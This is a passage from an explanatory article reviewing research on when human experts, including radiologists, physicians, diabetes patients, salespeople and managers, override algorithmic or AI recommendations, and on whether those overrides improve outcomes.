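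By this standard, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that if one patient has the condition and another doesn't, the AI gives the first a higher probability 85% of the time. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with a radiologist's unaided reading scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

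When clinicians saw the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but they were no more accurate on average and took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

#### Two mistakes in using the AI

The AI's predictions improved radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also improved accuracy among radiologists who were unsure, but reduced it among those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the condition.

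Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Write the chance that a condition is present as odds, meaning the probability that it is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Let $L$ be the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. Someone who weighs both sources correctly multiplies their own odds by $L$. The radiologists behaved roughly as if they used

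$$\text{final odds} = (\text{own odds})^{0.88} \times L^{0.26}$$

If a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% (odds of 0.25) and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by 9, the correct answer is 69% (odds of 2.25). With the radiologists' weights, the answer is about 34%.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people give the AI too little weight. But underweighting the AI can't explain why it made some readings worse, because a radiologist who moves too little toward the right answer still ends up closer to it.

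The second mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as fresh evidence when it comes from the X-ray the radiologist has already read. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and the AI gives one patient a 30% chance of having it. On its own, this prediction multiplies the odds by about 3.9. But the radiologist has already noticed the same cloudy patch and put the chance at 50%. If 40% of patients with this pair of readings turn out to have the condition, the radiologist should lower the estimate to 40%. With the weights above, treating the AI's prediction as fresh evidence instead raises the estimate to about 59%.

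The radiologists did something similar. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, they gave higher probabilities on average with the prediction than without it, although they should have adjusted downward. Persuading them to trust the AI more could make this worse. In the example, a radiologist who gave the AI full weight but still counted the same patch twice would estimate 79%.

To check the explanation, Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by how this double counting should affect them. They measured error as the gap between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which they coded as 1 or 0.

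| Expected effect of double counting | Share of readings | Change in error when radiologists saw the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the estimate the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves it the right way, possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves it the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The AI had large effects on individual readings, but they canceled out. Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.002, compared with an average error of 0.22.

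The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite later work in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would gain. People with a realistic view of their own accuracy tended to gain more.

#### Giving each case to one or the other

If radiologists misuse the AI's predictions, a hospital might do better to decide who reads each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases for detecting cloudy areas in the lungs, sorting them by the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist costs 10 dollars per patient and that the AI is free. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as bad as a missed diagnosis.

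The best way to assign cases to the AI or to radiologists depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If it is below $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As the cost rises, more cases go to radiologists, up to 51%. These are mostly cases where the AI is unsure, and in most of them the radiologist should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with having radiologists read every case, this arrangement leads to fewer costly mistakes and saves about $4.90 per patient, since nearly half the patients no longer need a radiologist.

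The result of the calculation would change if radiologists weighed the AI's predictions correctly. Radiologists would then see the predictions in most of the cases they handled, because the extra information couldn't make their decisions worse. But even if a missed diagnosis cost 10,000 dollars, the AI would still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would make the same decision.

There are three reasons to be cautious about putting this into practice. A radiologist who receives only the cases that the AI finds difficult may start to expect disease and read the X-rays differently. The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, while a real X-ray can show several. Finally, the radiologists had little time to learn the tool, with only fifty examples of its output before they began. About 60% had used some AI tool for radiology before, but the experiment doesn't show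 how they would have used this one after a year.

### Blood clots: what changed over two years

Radiologists in a large hospital system did have time to learn. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed nearly 400 of them as the hospital system gradually introduced an AI tool that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved the tool, and the data cover more than 100,000 scans.

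Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. Whether most overrides remove a diagnosis or add one depends on how many scans the AI flags. At these rates, if it flags 100 out of 1,000 scans, radiologists reject 16 of the flags and report a clot in 27 of the other 900 scans. Overrides that add a diagnosis outnumber those that remove one whenever the AI flags fewer than about 16% of scans.

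Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half of them, while others accepted nearly all. Women were 6 percentage points less likely than men to override the AI. Moderate users of the tool agreed with it more often than light or heavy users did.

The drop from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned to trust a good tool or that they stopped checking it, and agreement rates alone can't show which. If about one flag in ten is a false alarm, a 12% rejection rate is close to ideal. If one in four is a false alarm, radiologists are now accepting many of them, and some patients may be taking blood thinners they don't need.

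Unlike the X-ray experiment, this study included patient outcomes. Mortality didn't change after the tool was introduced, even though the number of scans rose by 16%. Diagnostic speed stayed about the same, and the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues interpret this as better workflow without harm to patients. But the study compares having the tool with not having it, so it doesn't measure the effect of discretion on the system as a whole.

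### Doctors with language models

It is harder to say what counts as an override when a doctor uses a chatbot than when a radiologist uses a neural network that reads scans. The network gives its prediction whether or not the radiologist wants it, but the doctor has to ask the chatbot and may never see advice that would have helped.

Access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, made little difference to physicians' scores in the best-known early trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2024. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with conventional resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases.

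The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, in which case their overrides would have been harmful. Goh and colleagues also suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts or stuck too closely to their initial ideas. A physician who asked GPT-4 only about a drug's side effects, for instance, would have had no diagnosis to override. The trial tested none of these explanations.

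*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* looked at what physicians in two randomized trials typed into the chatbot. Some pasted the whole case, while others pasted parts of it, wrote a summary or entered short queries as they would in a search engine. Pasting the whole case and entering short queries were the most common approaches. None of the four was associated with higher scores, so how much of the case the physicians shared can't alone explain their results.

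#### When the doctor has to see the AI's opinion

*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomized trial of 70 clinicians that avoided part of this problem by ensuring that they saw the AI's diagnosis. In two of the arrangements, the clinician and a customized GPT model assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point. Some clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others gave theirs first.

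Clinicians were 85% accurate when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI alone was 90% accurate. This puts the system effect of discretion at −5 to −8 percentage points, but the difference between the clinicians and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish that letting clinicians decide reduced accuracy. It does show that a system designed around disagreement can bring doctors much closer to the AI's performance than GPT-4 did in the 2024 trial.

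In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a randomized trial that ran from November 2023 to April 2024, 92 physicians decided how to treat or test patients in five written cases. GPT-4 improved their scores, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but added about two minutes per case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* tested several ways of presenting a model's advice on radiology cases. The format made a large difference, and neither the model's standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses produced a clear improvement.

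| Task and advice | Change in score, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with access to GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | +2 | −4 to 8 |
| Treatment and testing decisions with GPT-4 | +6.5 | 2.7 to 10.2 |
| Diagnosis, AI's opinion first (*From Tool to Teammate*) | +9.8 | 4.6 to 15 |
| Diagnosis, clinician's opinion first (*From Tool to Teammate*) | +6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
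| Radiology cases, model's standard answer | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Radiology cases, list of possible diagnoses | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |

All of these changes are relative to doctors without the AI, so they don't show whether the doctors' overrides improved on its advice.

Algorithmic advice can also help doctors by saving time. In a randomized trial reported in RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026), doctors needed less time per case when they used Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis, but they were no more accurate.

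#### Why better models make overriding harder

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4. Medical Economics reports a comparison in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while twenty internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. In another comparison, a Microsoft system diagnosed 56 difficult cases correctly about four times as often as physicians did, and at lower cost, but those physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Neither result measures overrides, because the physicians did not see the AI's answers.

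A better model changes what overrides are likely to achieve. Suppose a doctor corrects half of an AI's mistakes but also overrides 10% of its correct diagnoses.

| AI's correct diagnoses out of 100 | Mistakes corrected | Correct diagnoses lost | Final number correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 6 | 74 |
| 90 | 5 | 9 | 86 |

The doctor is equally skilled at spotting mistakes in both rows. The overrides add 14 correct diagnoses with the weaker AI but remove 4 with the stronger one. This is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that human-AI teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI is better than the human. A hospital that measured the value of its doctors' overrides with one model would need to measure it again after upgrading the model.

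Patients could still be better off with the overrides, though, if the five corrected diagnoses were heart attacks and the nine lost ones were minor infections.

### Medication alerts

Doctors override medication alerts far more often than they override algorithmic diagnoses, and in some settings they override more than 90% of alerts. This may be because most of the alerts are useless rather than because doctors are reckless.

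If a hospital's prescribing software produces 1,000 alerts a week and 50 of them warn of a real danger to the patient, a doctor who acts on those 50 and overrides the rest makes no mistakes and has an override rate of 95%. A doctor who overrides 95% of alerts at random has the same rate but misses about 47 of the 50 dangers.

A hospital can also lower its override rate without changing anyone's treatment. If doctors override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and 800 of those are warnings that doctors always ignore, turning those 800 off leaves 200 alerts and 100 overrides. The override rate falls from 90% to 50%. Patients may benefit later if doctors who see fewer false alarms pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

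Reviewers can judge each override by checking the patient's record for a good reason. For example, a doctor might override an allergy warning because the patient has since taken the drug safely. The physician in the kidney trial who refused an ACE inhibitor because of the patient's earlier swelling was also correcting the alert, and following the alert could have caused serious harm.

Even a careful review measures whether decisions were appropriate, not whether patients were harmed. A patient can take two interacting drugs without ill effect, or react badly after a justified override. To measure harm, a hospital has to count injuries and compare that count with the number that would have occurred if doctors had heeded the alerts.

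### Patients who override their insulin dose

Several times a day, people with type 1 diabetes decide how much insulin to take, often with a recommendation from an insulin pump or an app. The person who overrides the algorithm is also the patient affected by the decision.

A typical calculator adds the insulin needed for a meal to the amount needed to correct high blood sugar, and subtracts the insulin still working from earlier doses:

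$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrates}}{\text{grams covered per unit}} + \frac{\text{blood sugar} - \text{target}}{\text{drop per unit}} - \text{active insulin}$$

A person with a blood sugar of 180 and a target of 120 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrates. If each unit of insulin covers 10 grams or lowers blood sugar by 30, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active, the recommended dose is 6 + 2 − 1 = 7 units. That may be too much if the person is about to go for a long run, because exercise also lowers blood sugar and the formula doesn't account for it.

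Patients commenting on T1D Exchange, a website for people with type 1 diabetes, describe overrides of this kind. One takes less than the recommended dose before being particularly active. Another takes half the dose immediately and sets a reminder to take the rest later, which changes the timing but not necessarily the total. A third aims for lower blood sugar than the pump's target, which reflects a different goal rather than private information. These anecdotes don't show whether the overrides worked.

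*What Drives Algorithm Use?* (Lin, Kim and Tong, 2022) studied what leads patients with type 1 diabetes to use an algorithm. Lin's *Revisiting the Cause of Algorithm Aversion* analyzed 221,000 insulin-dosing decisions to test a common explanation for algorithm aversion, that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm after it errs than in themselves after their own mistakes.

The patients did the opposite. Their use of the algorithm fell less after one of its mistakes than it rose after one of their own. A hypothetical patient who uses the algorithm for 60% of doses might drop to 58% after a bad result from the algorithm, but rise to 65% after a bad result from their own dose. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, the patient will gradually rely on the algorithm more.

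A laboratory experiment helped explain why earlier research had found the opposite. People's reactions to mistakes favored human judgment when they made a single decision, as in the earlier research, but favored the algorithm when they made repeated decisions, as diabetes patients do. Lin concludes that seeing an algorithm perform may increase its use over time.

These findings concern how often patients use the algorithm, not whether their blood sugar was better or worse when they overrode it.

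Trials of dosing algorithms measure health more directly. Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Algorithm That Recommends Insulin Dose Adjustments Shows Promise* (2026) describes an algorithm that sends weekly dose recommendations. Its users increased their time in a safe blood-sugar range from 54.1% to 75.3%, while people who monitored themselves went from 50.2% to 55.3%. The users' gain was about 16 percentage points larger, or nearly four hours a day. In a 2023 trial described by Medical Economics, patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from a physician.

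Gains this large suggest that patients should have a good reason to override a recommendation. But, as with robo-advisers, these averages combine the recommendations people followed with those they overrode.

### Radiologists who reorder their queue

Doctors can also override the order in which a system assigns their cases. In *Discretionary Task Ordering*, Ibanez, Clark and colleagues studied 2.4 million radiological diagnoses by doctors who were each assigned a queue of cases. The doctors were supposed to read the oldest case first, a simple rule that did not involve AI.

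Doctors departed from the order of cases they were given more than 42% of the time, according to Entrepreneur's *Flexibility Can Actually Hurt Your Productivity*. They tended to group similar cases, such as scans of the same body part, and to choose cases they expected to finish quickly. More experienced doctors reordered more.

Both habits made the doctors slower, although they sound efficient. Pearson reports in *Rads who march to their own worklist beat cost their practices time* that reading time rose by 13%. The researchers estimated that following the assigned order would have saved the practice 2,494 hours a year and raised its annual profit by 3%.

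Doctors might reorder the queue more on days when cases are harder. To account for this, the researchers made an instrumental variables estimate using the random assignment of cases to doctors' queues, like the estimate described earlier for the right to override.

The results for grouping similar cases help explain the loss. Doctors worked faster when similar cases happened to arrive one after another, but more slowly when they grouped the cases themselves. The difference seems to be the time spent searching the queue and choosing a case. Suppose reading a second knee scan straight after the first saves 20 seconds, but finding it in the queue takes 40. The doctor will notice that the second scan went quickly but may not count the search time.

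Choosing the quickest cases first lowered productivity even more. Experience reduced the losses, but Ibanez and colleagues found that experienced doctors also used their discretion the most.

Hospitals may gain from letting the software group similar cases, since radiologists would keep the benefit of repetition without spending time searching for those cases. But the study measured the speed of the work, not diagnostic accuracy or patient outcomes. A radiologist who moves a suspected stroke to the front of the queue may lose a minute of working time and save the patient from serious disability.

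The same conflict is sharper with donated organs, because moving one patient up the list means passing over another. In the United States, a computer ranks the patients who match each organ, and staff are supposed to offer it to them in order. Staff sometimes skip down the list and offer the organ to a hospital that is likely to accept it, usually because the organ is deteriorating and they fear it will go to waste.

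Suppose staff offer 100 kidneys out of order and surgeons transplant all of them. The records show 100 placements, but if 60 of those kidneys would have been transplanted in the normal order anyway, the overrides added only 40 transplants. The other 60 kidneys went to patients lower on the list instead of patients higher up.

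## Why experts override, and when they know more than the algorithm

The record of an override doesn't show why the expert made it. A car-parts buyer who keeps a part that the algorithm flagged for removal may know that a local repair chain is about to order dozens of that part. But the buyer may also judge identical parts differently from one day to the next, want to avoid complaints from store managers, distrust the algorithm, or never have learned how often it is right. Only the first of these causes, knowledge the algorithm lacks, clearly favors letting the buyer decide. Each cause leaves a different pattern across many decisions.

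| Cause | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| Private information | Overrides beat the recommendation on average, including among cases with the same recorded data |
| Noise | The expert treats similar cases differently, and a formula fitted to the expert's past decisions does better than the expert |
| Different goals | Overrides lean in one direction and change when pay or blame changes |
| Algorithm aversion | The same advice gets less weight when people think it comes from a machine |
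| Missing feedback | Overrides persist where some outcomes stay hidden, and fade where experts see them all |

### Private information and the broken leg

Private information is usually called a "broken-leg" case in this field, after Meehl's example of a professor who goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. The example also shows why looking for such cases is risky. Over 100 Fridays, someone who always predicts a movie is right 90 times. An observer who overrides that prediction only for the broken leg is right 91 times. If the observer also overrides it on nine other Fridays because the professor looks tired, the professor will still go on about eight of them, and the observer's total falls to 84.

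An expert who recognizes real broken legs can still waste that knowledge by combining it with the algorithm's advice in the wrong way. For example, a planner might forecast weekly demand for a store where, to keep the numbers simple, the algorithm's forecast is exactly right in ordinary weeks. In one week out of five, a local festival adds 50 units of demand that the algorithm's forecast leaves out. The planner knows about the festivals and their effect but uses the sales history poorly, so the planner's own forecast is always off by 20 units, too high as often as too low.

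| Method | Error in an ordinary week | Error in a festival week | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 50 | 10 |
| Planner alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Halfway between the two | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Algorithm, but planner's forecast in festival weeks | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Algorithm, plus 50 in festival weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving the planner's and the algorithm's forecasts equal weight is worse than ignoring the planner, even though the planner knows something valuable. No other fixed weight would help either, because if the planner's forecast gets a weight of $w$, the average error is $10 + 6w$ for any weight up to about 0.7, and higher still beyond that. The planner needs to change the algorithm's forecast a lot in festival weeks and not at all in other weeks.

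In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people tend to use a constant weighted average of their own prediction and an algorithm's, whether or not they have useful private information. The researchers call this naive advice weighting. In their online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Naive advice weighting made them follow the algorithm too closely when they had useful private information and too loosely when they didn't, and it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

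People seem to err partly because they don't know what the algorithm already takes into account. In a second experiment, participants saw which facts the algorithm used, and their error fell by 25%. In a third, participants were steered away from averaging and toward using only their private information to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

The last row of the table shows why that works. A planner who states only the adjustment for the festival avoids the 20-unit error that comes with forecasting the whole quantity. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proves more generally that when human judgment contains random error, asking people how much the algorithm should adjust for information it lacks leads to more accurate predictions than asking them for a forecast.

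The radiologists who counted the same cloudy patch twice made a related mistake by treating evidence the algorithm had also used as if only they had it. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a model of when AI advice improves decisions and when it makes them worse.

### Noise, and models of the expert

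People often decide the same case differently on different days. One way to remove this noise is to use an expert's past decisions to build a formula that predicts what the expert would decide, and then follow the formula. Psychologists call this *judgmental bootstrapping*. The formula can make better decisions than the expert, even though it is built without data on how the expert's decisions turned out.

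Suppose the best price for an order is $f(x) + u$, where $f(x)$ depends on recorded facts such as weight and cost, and $u$ on something only the salesperson knows, such as how urgently the client needs the metal. The salesperson charges $f(x) + u + e$, where $e$ is noise from mood, fatigue or the last phone call. A formula fitted to many past prices recovers $f(x)$ and loses both $u$ and $e$. If each averages zero, the salesperson's average squared error is the variance of $e$ and the formula's is the variance of $u$, so the formula is better whenever

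$$\operatorname{Var}(e) > \operatorname{Var}(u)$$

A formula that copies an expert's decisions outperforms the expert when the expert's noise is larger than the expert's private information. It can't correct a mistake that the expert makes every time. If the salesperson always undercharges for large orders, the formula will undercharge for them too.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tried this in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* at an American company that sells aluminum and other metals to industrial clients. The company has no price list, and its salespeople price each order themselves. The researchers fitted a separate linear regression for each of 17 salespeople, using about 140,000 pricing decisions from 2016 and early 2017.

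They then ran an experiment over eight business days and 4,142 priced items. A salesperson first entered a price as usual. For about 60% of quotes, chosen at random, the salesperson then received an email with the price their own model recommended, and could accept, edit or ignore it. For the rest, the email only repeated the salesperson's price, so that both groups had a reason to look again. Gross profit averaged $105 per item with the recommendations and $94 without, a gain of about 11%. The gain came from clients accepting more quotes rather than from higher profit on each sale.

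The size of that gain is less certain than its direction. Salespeople moved their price toward the model's on 19% of items when they could see it and on 14% when they couldn't, so the recommendations changed few prices. Clients also accepted more of the items whose price the salesperson hadn't changed (52% with recommendations, 45% without). Clients usually accept or reject a quote as a whole, so a lower price on one item may have helped sell the others, but some of the 11% gain may still be due to chance.

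The experiment gives clearer evidence of the noise. Salespeople set lower margins the day after many quotes had sold, although the new orders were unrelated to the old ones. Seeing the model's price removed most of this effect. Successful days also made salespeople less likely to move their prices toward the model's.

There were also signs that salespeople had private information. On 44 items, salespeople saw that the model recommended a lower price and raised theirs instead. Clients accepted 52% of these, compared with 26% of 42 similar items where the salesperson raised the price without seeing the model's recommendation. Perhaps only salespeople with a good reason went against a recommendation they had seen, but the numbers are small.

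The company wouldn't let the models set prices alone, so Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer estimated the effect on profit with a statistical model of how clients respond to prices. On 11,621 later quotes, full automation would have raised expected profit by 4.9%. Sending 68% of quotes to the models and the rest to the salespeople would have raised it by 7.8%. If these estimates are right, noise in the salespeople's pricing reduced profit more than their private information increased it overall, but not on every kind of order.

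### Different goals

Noise pushes decisions in both directions, while a difference in goals usually pushes them in one. At Alibaba, the direction of a packer's override hints at its cause. Packers who choose a smaller box than the algorithm recommended may have information about the goods that the algorithm lacks, while those who choose a larger one may want to save effort.

An expert's goal in overriding an algorithm need not be selfish. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite pricing research by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca in which managers followed and overrode advice in a pattern consistent with stock and sales being more salient to them than revenue. A manager who cuts prices to clear the shelves may believe the company wants this.

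Fear of blame is harder to detect because it can suppress overrides as well as cause them, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Albright argues that lenient recommendations swayed bail judges by protecting them from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. The judges may also have followed the recommendations because they believed them.

A change in incentives helps to separate the effects of experts' goals from those of their knowledge, because their information stays the same. When the American bank began paying loan officers by volume, the same officers, with the same access to borrowers, approved more and larger loans.

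### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named algorithm aversion in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). They ran five experiments with forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well MBA applicants would do. Participants first saw forecasts from a statistical model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the person. The researchers' explanation, which Lin later tested on insulin doses, is that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a human's.

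Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. Participants estimated things like a person's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then received advice and could revise their answer. The usual measure of how much the advice counts is

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

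Someone who first estimates 100, is advised 140 and settles on 120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ordinary people gave more weight to the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people.

Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and they could adjust their estimates partway toward its advice instead of choosing one forecaster. Appreciation of the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. But seeing errors doesn't always turn people against an algorithm. Logg and colleagues cite earlier work by Dijkstra, in which people preferred arguments from an "expert system" to the same arguments from a human, even after seeing the system err.

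Professionals who forecast for a living gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did, and this made them less accurate. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the experts also preferred their own judgment to advice from another person. Their giving the algorithm less weight therefore looks more like confidence in themselves than dislike of machines.

The metals salespeople behaved similarly. The advice copied their own pricing, yet one refused it because they had "already put a lot of thought into pricing the quote". Many thought the tool might help colleagues but that their own clients were different.

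Newer evidence also points to overconfidence. Agarwal and Moehring (2025, revised August 2026), who also worked on the X-ray study, found that people gave AI predictions too little weight in fact-checking, more because they overrated their own information than because they underrated the AI. In the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave a weight of 0.65 to advice from a company's AI and 0.55 to advice from either a personal AI or a human expert. The confidence interval for the human expert runs from 0.37 to 0.71, so the experiment doesn't establish a preference for either kind of adviser, but it shows no sign of aversion to AI.

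Some people still prefer human advisers. The German bank customers described earlier followed identical advice more often when a banker was involved. But *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites research by Snyder and colleagues in which people relied more on algorithms when they had to decide quickly and when the algorithms outperformed humans.

Giving little weight to an algorithm's advice is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. To show aversion, a researcher needs to compare that weight with the weight the same people give to equally good human advice. Most override logs don't contain this comparison.

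### Missing feedback

An expert with no bias against machines can still keep overriding one that is more accurate than they are. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, De Véricourt and Gurkan model a doctor who decides which patients need a biopsy, with advice from a machine that may be more or less accurate than the doctor. A biopsy shows whether the machine was right. If the doctor doesn't order one, nobody finds out, so the doctor's opinion of the machine doesn't change.

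Suppose a good machine flags 90% of cancers and 10% of healthy patients, while a poor one flags 70% and 20%. Whenever a biopsy confirms a flagged cancer, the doctor should multiply the odds that the machine is good by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Whenever a flagged patient turns out to be healthy, the doctor should multiply those odds by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5.

Now suppose the machine is good and the doctor trusts it, so only flagged patients get a biopsy. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have cancer.

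| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, so the doctor learns the truth | 90 | 90 |
| Cleared, so nobody learns the truth | 10 | 810 |

The doctor sees one false alarm for every cancer found. Each cancer found multiplies the doctor's odds that the machine is good by 1.29, and each false alarm multiplies them by 0.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 0.64, so the doctor's trust falls even though the machine is good. The machine also correctly cleared 810 patients, which would have more than made up for the false alarms in the doctor's estimate, but nobody tested those patients, so the doctor never learned that the machine was right.

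Once trust has fallen far enough, the doctor relies on their own judgment and orders biopsies for some patients whom the machine cleared. Many of these patients turn out to be healthy, which restores trust, and the cycle begins again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the cycle never ends if cases that need action are rare enough. With the accuracy figures above, "rare enough" means that fewer than about 23% of patients have cancer.

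When cases that need action are common, the doctor can make the opposite mistake. If half of the 1,000 patients have cancer and the machine is the poor one, a doctor who trusts it sees it find 350 cancers and raise 100 false alarms. The doctor then trusts it more, without learning of the 150 cancers it missed, and may end up certain that it is the better machine.

The model assumes that doctors learn only from the cases they check, which *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls verification bias. A perfectly rational doctor could also learn from the number of flags, because at the 10% cancer rate a good machine would flag 180 of the 1,000 patients and a poor one 250. In practice, missed cancers also tend to become apparent eventually.

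These results are theorems, not observations of real doctors. They are useful mainly for showing that persistent overriding need not come from mistrust, the point that ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) emphasizes. The insulin-dose data fit the theory, since patients see their blood sugar after every dose, whoever chose it. Lin concluded that seeing the algorithm perform may increase its use. A hospital could look for the same pattern by comparing override rates for decisions with and without routine follow-up.

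### What managers in Peru knew

A field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency shows what an organization can lose when it takes away discretion. The agency's legal analysts prepare cases against companies that break environmental rules, and managers had always decided which analyst got each case. In 2023 the agency built an algorithm to assign the cases instead. It used each case's complexity, legal deadline and expected processing time to fill the analysts' lists without exceeding their capacity. The algorithm solved a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space, and used no machine learning.

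*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports results for 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The agency randomly chose which analysts would get their cases from the algorithm and which would get them from their managers. Having the algorithm assign cases instead of the managers lowered the share finished by the end of the year by 5 percentage points, from 44% under the managers.

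The estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and without adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, it shrinks to 4.3 points and is not significant. The researchers found no effect on fines or appeals, so the managers' analysts don't seem to have worked faster by being careless.

The managers' advantage seems to have come from matching analysts to cases. Under the managers, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case. Under the algorithm, the gap was 3 points and not statistically significant. The algorithm made little difference to simple cases, but its effect on complex cases was 8.7 points worse, a difference that is again significant only at the 10% level. Since almost half of the cases were complex, this accounts for nearly the whole loss.

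Some of what the managers knew was private information. They saw every day how well analysts wrote and coped with deadlines, which the agency's data did not record. But the agency did record years of experience, which is how the researchers detected that managers were sending complex cases to experienced analysts. A better algorithm could have done the same.

The timing also favored the managers, who assigned their cases later than the algorithm did. When the agency ran the algorithm in June, it hadn't yet hired 34 of the 104 analysts on its lists, so the algorithm was assigning cases to people nobody knew. The managers also had fewer analysts to think about than usual, because the algorithm had taken over the rest, so they may have chosen more carefully.

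The experiment compared managers alone with the algorithm alone, so it doesn't measure overrides. Managers who could have seen the algorithm's lists and changed them might have done better than either. One result is weak evidence for this. For a random selection of cases, analysts also saw completion dates that the algorithm suggested but didn't enforce. Showing a date raised timely completion by about 5 points among cases that managers had assigned, but made almost no difference among those the algorithm had assigned.

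### When overrides tend to help

The managers in Peru, the Zhejiang loan officers who learned about a borrower's family, and the car-parts buyers who kept growth-stage parts all had information that the algorithm didn't use. In each case, one could have guessed in advance where the algorithm would lack information. For example, new parts have little sales history and new analysts have no track record.

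The uncertainty of an algorithm's predictions can sometimes show where it is weak. In the metals experiment, recommendations helped profit less on items where the model's range of likely prices was wide. The later simulation likewise favored the salespeople on quotes with several items or with very high or low weights or costs. In fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring found it best to automate cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

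But a case that is hard for an algorithm may be even harder for the expert. The American car-loan system beat its underwriters by the widest margin on complex loans. Those underwriters earned commissions and may have had little private information about the borrowers, while the metals salespeople spoke to their clients and often knew them well. Complexity helps predict good overrides only if the expert has information the algorithm lacks and a reason to use it in the organization's interest.

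The size of an override is also a limited signal of whether the expert knows more than the algorithm. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggest that a small gap between a salesperson's price and the model's is probably noise, while a large one is more likely to reflect something the salesperson knows. They cite forecasting research in which large adjustments improved accuracy and small ones didn't, and Fildes and colleagues found the same. But incentives can also lead to large overrides, as when a loan officer earns a bonus for loan volume.

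Officials who run cash transfer or public works programs may know a great deal about the people they serve and still decide worse than a rule would, because incentives can matter more than information. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite studies of such programs in which limiting officials' discretion helped by reducing favoritism or theft.

#### Whether AI that reads more leaves experts with less to add

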